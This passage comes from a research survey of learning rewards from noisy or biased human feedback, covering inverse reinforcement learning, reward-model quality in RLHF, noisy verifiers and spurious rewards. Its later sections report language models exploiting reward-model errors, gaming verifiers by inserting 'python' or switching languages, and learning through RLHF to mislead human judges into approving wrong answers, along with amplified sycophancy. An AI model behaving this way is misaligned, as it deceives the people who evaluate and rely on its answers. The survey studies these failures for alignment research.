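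With flawless comparisons, how much the learner can recover depends on the environment. In the best case, it recovers everything except the scale of the rewards, perhaps because it can find out that three coins beat a diamond but two don't. In the worst case, it learns only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. Skalse and colleagues conclude that noisy comparisons are less ambiguous than flawless ones, but stress that this depends on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

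Both conditions are hard to meet. After 100 judgments of a pair with a true gap of 1, the estimated gap will still typically be off by about 0.2. Large gaps are even harder to measure. The teacher makes about one mistake in 400 when the gap is 6 and one in 22,000 when it is 10, so 100 judgments would probably be unanimous in both cases. A reward model can pool evidence from many pairs, but it still needs enough mistakes to learn from.

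Agents often learned poorly from Lee and colleagues' Stochastic teacher, which followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so accuracy probably matters more when labels are limited. How much better one option is than another also matters less in tasks where chance plays little part, because the agent can aim for the best outcome.

### Close calls and hidden differences

A learner that assumes the wrong form of noise will misjudge how much better one option is than another. Suppose a teacher gets 10% of comparisons wrong, however large the gap between the options. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry formula will infer a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, for every pair. If A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, A should beat C by 4.4, but the learner will infer 2.2 for that pair too.

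People may also disagree because a difference between two options is hard to see. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this by multiplying each difference by the attention people give it. A learner then can't tell from the labels alone whether a 50–50 split means that the options are equally good or that one is much better in a way nobody noticed.

In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Suppose people judge each pair 100 times. They prefer A to B 60 times, A to C 60 times and B to C 88 times, so the majority is right about every pair. But B wins 128 comparisons in total and A wins 120, so a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula ranks B first. More labels with the same percentages wouldn't correct the ranking.

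The problem may be small in practice. In 15,001 votes comparing language models, Xing found more inconsistency of this kind than chance would explain, but giving each model a single score lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. Part of that loss was sampling noise, and the inconsistency could have come from pooling votes from different people on different questions.

Xing also reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each answer carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. The same increase in the difference affected some people's answers six times as strongly as others', so a learner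 that pools their labels can't assume that choosing one bar 73% of the time means the same gap for everyone.

Other researchers therefore measure strength of preference more directly, so the learner doesn't have to rely on people's mistakes to infer it. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) combines choices with response times, using a method that keeps small errors in the response-time model from biasing the learned rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) also learns strength from response times. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) asks people how much they would pay for the answer they prefer.

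### Writing a bias into a person's plans

Mistakes can also be informative when a person demonstrates a task instead of judging clips. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from someone's actions the rewards they are trying to earn. To do this, it needs a model, called a planner, of how people turn rewards into actions.

A rational planner can use the Bellman update, which calculates the value V of each state from the values of the states that could come next:

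V(s) = the highest value, over all actions a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γV(s′))

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, r is the reward for that step, and γ is the discount. The planner starts with every value at zero and repeats the update until the values stop changing. In the small grid from the first section, the square beside the goal is worth 9 after one update, and the next square back is worth 8 after two. The starting square reaches its correct value of 6 after four updates. Someone who stopped after two updates would value the start at −2 and have no reason to prefer any first move.

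Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, described eight biases as changes to this update. Each has a setting that controls its strength.

| Bias | Change to the update |
|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | Better actions are more likely, but the best one isn't certain; higher β means less noise |
| Illusion of control | Each probability is raised to the power n, then rescaled |
| Optimism or pessimism | Outcomes become more or less likely in the person's mind depending on their value |
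| Prospect bias | Large rewards and losses count for less than their full size, and losses can weigh more than gains |
| Extremal | The best single moment counts more than the total |
| Myopic discount | γ is too low |
| Myopic planning | The person looks only h steps ahead |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discount is steep for the near future and gentler later |

With n = 2, someone who has an 80% chance of moving as intended plans as if the chance were 94%, which is an illusion of control. With n = 0.1, they plan as if it were 53%, so they underestimate their control.

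### Which biases helped

Chan and colleagues simulated people because nobody can know a real person's true rewards or choose their bias. They created 20 random environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner was told exactly which bias the simulated person had and how strong it was. It then watched up to 30 moves and calculated the probability of each reward function.

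For every bias except prospect bias, the learner inferred the rewards better at some setting than it did from a rational person. Optimism helped most, at a setting where a person facing an even chance of two outcomes one point apart believes the better one is 96% likely. "Illusion of control" at n = 0.1 came second, and Boltzmann noise at β = 10 came third. Many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. Prospect bias may not have helped because it only distorts the rewards, and the person then plans rationally for the distorted ones.

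Chan and colleagues found similar results on a five-by-five frozen lake with a hole and two rewards. In one example, the larger reward is worth 4 and the smaller is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person always goes around the hole to the larger reward, so their route doesn't show whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, but not if it is worth 0.

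Boltzmann noise helps for the same reason as it does in comparisons. In another example, one action earns nothing and the other earns 1, 2 or some larger whole number. A rational person always takes the second action, so their choices can't reveal how much it earns. At β = 1, a noisy person takes it 73% of the time if it earns 1 and 88% of the time if it earns 2, so enough of their choices would reveal the exact reward.

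The clearest figures come from a simulated driving task. A driver who plans three, five or seven steps ahead wants to merge between two slower cars while keeping up speed, and the learner must infer which of four weights the driver gives to speed. Chan and colleagues also estimated the reward with a second method, then tested how well a car drove when it maximised that estimate.

| Steps planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true weight | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Driving score |
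|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.86 |

The probabilities are geometric means calculated from the published losses. Guessing would give 25%, so the learner found out almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. That driver merged between the cars whatever weight it gave to speed. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

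A much better estimate of the reward improved the driving only modestly, from 0.86 to 0.94 or 0.98, where 1 is the best possible score. The second method also started its search from the true reward, an advantage a real learner would not have.

### When knowing the reward is worth the trouble

An agent that only has to repeat the same task can copy a rational person. As long as it can reach the larger reward on the frozen lake, it doesn't matter whether the smaller one is worth 1 or 0. But if the larger reward disappears, that value determines whether the agent should cross the ice for the smaller one.

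Skalse and colleagues reached a compatible result. A rational person's policy shows which actions are best in each state but reveals little about how much worse the others are. If the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, their policy narrows the possible rewards to ones whose differences are harmless as long as the environment stays the same.

Even then, rewards that produce the same behaviour can differ in ways that matter in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 10 and 0 have the same average as rewards of 5 and 5, so the person behaves the same way in both cases. If the first outcome becomes almost certain, the action is worth nearly 10 in one case and 5 in the other. Chan and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by giving the learner a short list of possible rewards.

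### When the learner assumes the wrong bias

A learner that makes the wrong assumption about a person's bias can end up with a less accurate estimate of the reward than it started with. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume Boltzmann noise but the person had another bias, the learner in many cases gave the true reward a lower probability than it had before observing any behavior.

On the frozen lake, a person who looks only a few steps ahead may go to a nearby reward because they haven't noticed a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person considered both will infer that the nearby reward is almost as large, and more trips like this will strengthen the mistaken inference.

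An approximate model of the person's bias was often enough to avoid the worst results. When the learner knew the type of bias but not its strength, it often did better than when it assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it recognised that the person was short-sighted, even if it confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon. But the learner needed a precise model to do better than it could with a rational person.

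Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in tasks with continuous actions, a small error in the learner's model of a person can do enormous harm. For any set of recordings, they could construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner expects but whose true rewards are far from the inferred ones. The construction relies on the person having strange habits at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely in real people.

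Their second result is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the person's real behaviour, in the states the person visits. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The result assumes that an action that becomes less likely as a reward rises never becomes more likely again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy this condition, but they also give a simple navigation task that doesn't.

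The guarantee can be very loose. If a person misjudges the environment's probabilities, the limit on the model's error grows with 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, with four actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is 80,000 times the size of the misjudgment.

In experiments, the errors were much more predictable. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position, and its estimate improved steadily as the researchers adjusted its model of the players from near-perfect play towards how they actually played. But the researchers knew which way to adjust the model, and someone who doesn't yet know the players' bias could adjust it the wrong way.

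### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also change as they practise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film.

If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which kind of film is best but not how much worse the others are. A viewer who settles on thrillers might like comedies almost as much or hate them. If the viewer instead keeps choosing with Boltzmann noise, the observer can estimate the rewards from how often they choose each kind, because a viewer who likes comedies almost as much as thrillers will keep watching them fairly often. The observer must know how noisy the choices are, since a small difference in reward with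 little noise produces the same pattern of choices as a large difference with more noise.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces the model of noise with a limit on how far each person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible. The learner can then rule out any reward that would put someone over their limit. If the demonstrations cover enough of the environment, this can recover the rewards that make the ideal behaviour optimal, even if nobody came close to that behaviour. The limits have to come from a source other than the demonstrations.

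### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Suppose someone in the small grid takes a shortest route to the goal. They may want to reach it and plan well. Or they may hate the goal and choose the worst action every time, or want nothing and walk that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same moves, so even knowing what the person would do in every square wouldn't tell us which one is right.

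In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that any reward can explain any behaviour if the learner is free to choose the planner. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward makes the program that describes them only slightly longer, so the explanation that someone wants a goal is about as simple as the explanation that they hate it. Explanations such as "this person always does exactly this, whatever the reward" can be simpler than a realistic account of someone's wishes and biases. The argument that realistic accounts are more complex is partly informal, since nobody has written one down in full.

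Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't get from behaviour alone. Chan and colleagues provided these in their simulations by telling the learner the person's bias.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the learner knows the rewards in some of the tasks. When some rewards are known, a neural network can first learn how the person plans, then use this to infer the rewards in other tasks.

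Learning the planner sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias. But an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person was usually better, because the network planned less accurately and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

### Learning the error model from data

Newer methods estimate one part of a planner instead of learning the whole thing. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with a simplified picture of a task, and infers from their actions what they tend to overlook. The method worked in small tasks and in simulated driving. In some of the small tasks, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to capture how people with limited attention behaved.

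For comparisons, a common approach is to estimate how reliable each person is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates reliability together with the correct labels, much as Erskine and colleagues did for critiques. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics involved, points out that using a single number for each person means assuming that person is equally reliable in every context. Some recent methods therefore let the estimate vary with the type of question.

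Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, let it vary with every label. A language model estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a known bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

where θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the Bradley–Terry formula, β multiplies the gap in reward, so a label with β near zero has little influence. The method judges the choice and not just the question. Someone who avoids a common trap therefore keeps their full influence.

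The researchers tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. A model trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained without it. But the labels were simulated, and the method needed 20 checked examples of each bias to correct the language model's judgments, as well as questions with known answers to choose k and θ.

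Horter and colleagues reduce the harm from biased labels, but they don't extract the extra information that Chan and colleagues found in biased behaviour. Since β can't fall below zero, Horter and colleagues' learner can only ignore a label that is almost certainly wrong. It can't treat it as evidence for the opposite label, as Erskine and colleagues' learner could.

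## Whether a more accurate reward signal trains a better language model

The labels that Horter and colleagues adjusted were for training language models, programs that write text by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model is the agent. It writes several answers to a prompt, another program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. In maths and coding, they often come from a verifier, a program that checks the final answer against a key or runs the code on test cases, and usually gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

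Reward models and verifiers both make mistakes. Several experiments since 2024 have cast doubt on whether reducing those mistakes produces a better language model.

### A perfectly accurate reward model can teach slowly

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a second property matters as well:

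reward variance = the average of (score − mean score)²

The average weights each answer to a prompt by how likely the language model currently is to give it. Unlike reward variance, accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and not on how far apart they are.

Suppose a language model gives answers A, B and C a third of the time each, where A is truly the best and C the worst. Two reward models score the answers as follows.

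| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 3 of 3 | 0.0003 |
| Less accurate | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 of 3 | 0.087 |

Most language models learn by policy gradient, a family of algorithms that adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, each answer has its own adjustable number, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its score minus the mean score. The mean score is 0.5 under both reward models. The accurate model raises A's number at a rate of 0.02/3, and the less accurate one raises it at 0.4/3, which is 20 times as fast. The less accurate model's mistake about B and C matters little, because the policy soon gives A instead of either.

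Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 20 would solve the problem here. But a reward model may already use the rest of its scale for answers that the language model almost never gives, such as gibberish at −1 and a masterpiece at 1. It can then rank every answer correctly and still give the usual answers nearly the same score.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time a language model needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to 1 over the cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. They also proved that a language model can learn much faster from an almost completely inaccurate reward model than from a perfect one, as long as the inaccurate one scores one good answer far above all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, the reward model could rank every pair that excludes the good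 answer wrongly, for an accuracy of 0.2%, and the language model would still learn to give the good answer.

Blackwell's theorem still holds, because the accurate reward model's scores contain the information a better learner would need. But policy gradient can fail to use that information well, because its updates depend on the size of the gaps between scores. If the language model instead writes several answers and the reward model is used only to pick one, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

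### Seven reward signals for one language model

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia itself rather than from a public collection of other models' answers. A sixth signal ranked answers in the same order as the true reward, but its scores were closer together.

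| Reward signal | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% from Pythia | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% from Pythia | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% from Pythia | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| None from Pythia | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True ranking, squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

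The researchers put all the signals on a common scale, so the differences in variance don't just reflect different units. The signal with compressed rewards trained the model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

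This lead did not last with longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and could start to fall, because the language model had begun to exploit the reward model's errors. An imperfect signal can therefore train a better language model than a more accurate one when training is short, as it often is in practice.

Across these signals, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass. An average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the researchers had built one of the signals to be accurate and slow. In another experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most but was too inaccurate to raise the true reward as much. Which of the four worked best also depended on the language model.

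In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did. They trained small language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and the result held for all three. They suggest that language models overfit to the most accurate reward models.

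The paper's evidence is weaker than its title suggests. The reward models for factuality ranged only from 64% to 77% accurate, and other reward models, with accuracies between 70% and 78%, scored the finished language models. A small advantage could therefore reflect scoring errors. Variance doesn't consistently explain the results. The reward models that produced the best language models gave more variable scores than the most accurate reward models for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

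### How underrating a mediocre answer can help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors in the reward make a language model improve faster than the true reward would. These errors give mediocre answers scores that are too low.

For example, a language model gives a bad answer 60% of the time, a mediocre one 39% and an excellent one 1%. Their true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the mean is 0.205. By the rule above, the push on the mediocre answer is 0.39 × 0.295 = 0.115, and the push on the excellent one is 0.01 × 0.795 = 0.008. The mediocre answer gets a push 14 times as strong just because it is more common. As the mediocre answer comes to dominate, the excellent one becomes even rarer, and progress almost stops.

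If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the mean drops to 0.01 and only the excellent answer gets a positive push. The language model improves more slowly at first but settles on the excellent answer several times sooner than with the true reward. Shang and colleagues proved that the delay with the true reward can be arbitrarily long.

Their proof covers a single prompt and a simplified language model, but the same problem can affect real training. They found that partial credit can be harmful when the language model is much more likely to give partly correct answers than fully correct ones. They also designed measures of reward-model quality that weight each ranking error by its expected harm. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

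Random noise would not have this benefit, because it would raise the mediocre answer's score as often as it lowered it. The helpful error is systematic, and its benefit depends on what the language model already tends to do. Other errors hardly matter, such as a wrong score for an answer the language model almost never gives.

### Flipping four rewards in ten

Verifiers can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a correct one. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate FP and rejects correct answers at rate FN, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference is

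J = 1 − FP − FN

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that random errors should slow learning, with its speed proportional to J, as long as J is positive. At J = 0 the rewards contain no information, and below zero they reinforce the wrong behavior. Experiments on programming tasks confirmed the boundary at zero.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested how much reward noise a language model could tolerate during training. They trained Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of them, so that every wrong answer to those problems earned 1 and every correct answer earned 0.

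The model started at about 5% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems. With correct rewards, its best score was 75.85%. With 40% of the rewards reversed, which makes J 0.2, its best score was 72.02%. With 50% reversed, training failed, as the formula predicts. On two harder tests, the best score was higher with 20% reversed than with none, but scores on those tests fluctuated a lot, and the researchers don't attribute the difference to the reversed rewards.

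Lv and colleagues think that wrong answers often contain useful reasoning, so rewarding them does less harm than it seems. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check". The model's best score was 70.21%. It later got worse because it kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out, however, that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of the rewards were reversed. The formula predicts only slower learning in that case, since J was 0.4.

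The researchers also disagree about which kind of flip is worse. Lv and colleagues reversed whole problems because they thought flipping individual answers would only slow learning. In coding experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping 10% of individual answers lowered the result by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups left the best result within 2 points of the clean run.

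### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models on rewards unrelated to the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-specialised version of Qwen, gained on MATH-500 from a starting score of 49.4%.

| What earned the reward | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
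| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But coin tosses and other uninformative rewards usually had little effect on Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, or made them worse. The more general Qwen2.5-7B did improve when rewarded for wrong answers.

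Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned before this training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of the answers with code right and 28% of the others. With every reward in the table, it soon used code more often, up to about 95% of the time with the coin toss. More than half of the average gain came from problems where it switched from ordinary language to code.

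Making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" had much of the same effect, raising the score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the scores of Llama models by more than 20 points. Habits other than writing code were also useful, because rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores when the researchers gave no reward to any answer that contained Python.

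A coin toss rewards good and bad answers equally often, so it is less clear how it could strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm. If the limit is 20%, an update stops pushing a word up once its probability has risen by a fifth. A word with a probability of 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a word at 90% never reaches it because its probability would have to rise to 108%. The limit therefore holds back rare words more than common ones, and the model increasingly favors the words it already preferred. When the researchers removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared, although scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

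### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a simpler explanation: Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem and asked to continue, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. The rates for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen2.5, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

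Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability. The original study had similar results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the cutoff for the models' training data. Uninformative rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards were clearly better.

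Part of the gain may also come from understating the model's score before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the standard chat formatting, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and found that the papers had understated them.

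These objections haven't settled the matter. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated that clipping has too small an effect to guide learning, though it makes answers less varied. They also obtained gains from random rewards with Llama and QwQ, so memorised problems in Qwen2.5-Math can't be the whole explanation. But their tests also mostly used MATH-500, and QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen. They cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made reasoning worse.

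*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a language model can already do. In one experiment, the prompts were strings of random text, either alone or after an instruction to solve a maths problem. The rewards were equally uninformative in both cases, but the results differed sharply. The prompt had evidently brought out behaviour that training could strengthen by chance.

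In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect any real improvement in ability. Even in the original figures, random rewards never beat correct ones.

### The pattern of errors matters more than their number

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other. One of them, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write code while a program added random false positives and false negatives to the test results. The table shows some of the best average scores on the true tests.

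| False negatives | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The model did about as well when one error rate was high as when both were low. But each result comes from a single random seed, except the 0.781, which averages two runs with the same seed. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between cells therefore mean little. The 0.781 is also surprisingly high, because the rewards in that cell are coin tosses. Some of the success in the other cells must have come from what the model could already do, or from reporting each run's best score.

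*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) put a language model's wrong answers in the answer key. It checked that these answers were wrong, since accidental correct answers could make noise look harmless. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy over five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. Unlike random flips, these errors are systematic because they reward mistakes that language models tend to make.

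Reward errors do the most damage when the model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean rewards. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. In another case, a verifier rejected correct answers in English, so the model learned to answer in Chinese.

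Accuracy figures can be misleading, partly because they don't show whether errors are random or repeated. Qwen coped with random flips that left only 60% of its rewards correct. But in a study that used language models as judges, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the trained model worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The two studies used different tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an 81% accurate judge that repeats its mistakes may well be a worse teacher than a 60% accurate one whose mistakes are random.

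Random errors can also lower a model's final score. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that they only delay learning, but training may stop before the model catches up. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, coding scores ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. In another study, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Naturally occurring errors can also reduce performance. In one set of 226,000 rejected maths answers, 38.5% were correct, and training with repaired rewards raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

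None of these experiments shows random noise beating a correct reward by more than the usual variation between runs. They show that some language models tolerate such noise, especially Qwen. Gupta and Joshi's review covers 46 training studies, and 44 of them used Qwen. Imperfect signals beat more accurate ones in a few cases, but not because of random mistakes. In Razin and colleagues' study, the imperfect reward models spread the scores further apart, and the errors that Shang and colleagues studied kept the language model away from mediocre answers. Gupta and Joshi also mention a judge with a checklist that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better language models.

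### From programs to people

Most of the teachers in these experiments were programs. The closest test with human judgments is another experiment by Lv and colleagues, who trained reward models on people's ratings of the helpfulness of paired answers. They used reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65% to train Qwen-2.5-7B, then had GPT-4o and human evaluators compare the resulting models on 200 questions.

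In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the language model trained with the 85% reward model beat the one trained with the 75% reward model by a net 4 percentage points, a gap small enough to be chance. It beat the one trained with the 65% reward model by 25 points. Adding a small bonus for the reasoning phrases whenever the reward model's score was low cut that gap to 8 points. All three reward models learned from the same kind of human labels, so the experiment shows how much error is tolerable in a reward model, but not in the human labels themselves.

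A reward model changes the nature of human mistakes. It averages out many of the random ones during fitting, but then repeats any that remain whenever a similar answer appears. The language model is therefore trained against a systematic error that it may learn to exploit. Qwen tolerated 40% flipped rewards in the maths experiments, but those rewards never went through a reward model, so 40% is not a safe limit for human raters' mistakes.

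Reward variance is also no reason to prefer careless raters, because noisier labels would usually lower it and so slow the language model's learning. In the Bradley–Terry formula, random mistakes move preferences closer to 50–50, so the fitted scores move closer together. Lv and colleagues found a variance of 0.19 for their 85% accurate reward model and 0.07 for their 65% accurate one, although the two models differed in their training, not in their raters.

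Choosing better comparisons for people to label seems more promising. Razin and colleagues' reward models had higher variance, and were more accurate on Pythia's answers, when more of their training pairs came from Pythia. Those trained mostly on other models' answers scored higher on the usual kind of accuracy test but trained Pythia poorly. For a fixed number of human labels, it may be better to use more of them on answers from the language model being trained, even if this lowers the reward model's accuracy on a public test.

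## When people approve answers that are wrong

Choosing better comparisons for people to label helps little if most of those people prefer the wrong answer. Suppose 101 judges each choose between a correct answer and an incorrect one, and each has a 70% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be wrong about once in 77,000 questions. If the judges are just as accurate but all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, however many judges there are.

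When most people prefer the same wrong answer, a learner that maximises approval moves towards it. If 70% of people prefer the wrong answer to some question, a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula scores it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the correct one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a standard kind of RLHF that raises the score while keeping the language model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × score), where β is how hard it pushes for a higher score, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

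Harder training, with a higher β, pushes the model further toward the answer most people prefer, even if that answer is wrong. A model that originally gave the wrong answer 10% of the time will give it 21% of the time at β = 1, 59% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 5. If 70% of people had preferred the correct answer instead, training at β = 5 would have cut the wrong answer to about 0.2%.

### More approval, but no more correct answers

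In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured approval and correctness before and after training. They used two small models, now long out of date: Llama-2-7B for a reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had three minutes for each question, though reading a whole passage would take about 15 minutes. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

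The training rewards came from automated scoring, not from these judges. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one fitted to people's earlier judgments of arguments about the same kind of passage and one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a couple of simple tests.

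The judges then assessed outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The table shows how their verdicts changed.

| Training reward | Approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

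True correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the judges did worse than random guessing. They hadn't become careless, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests.

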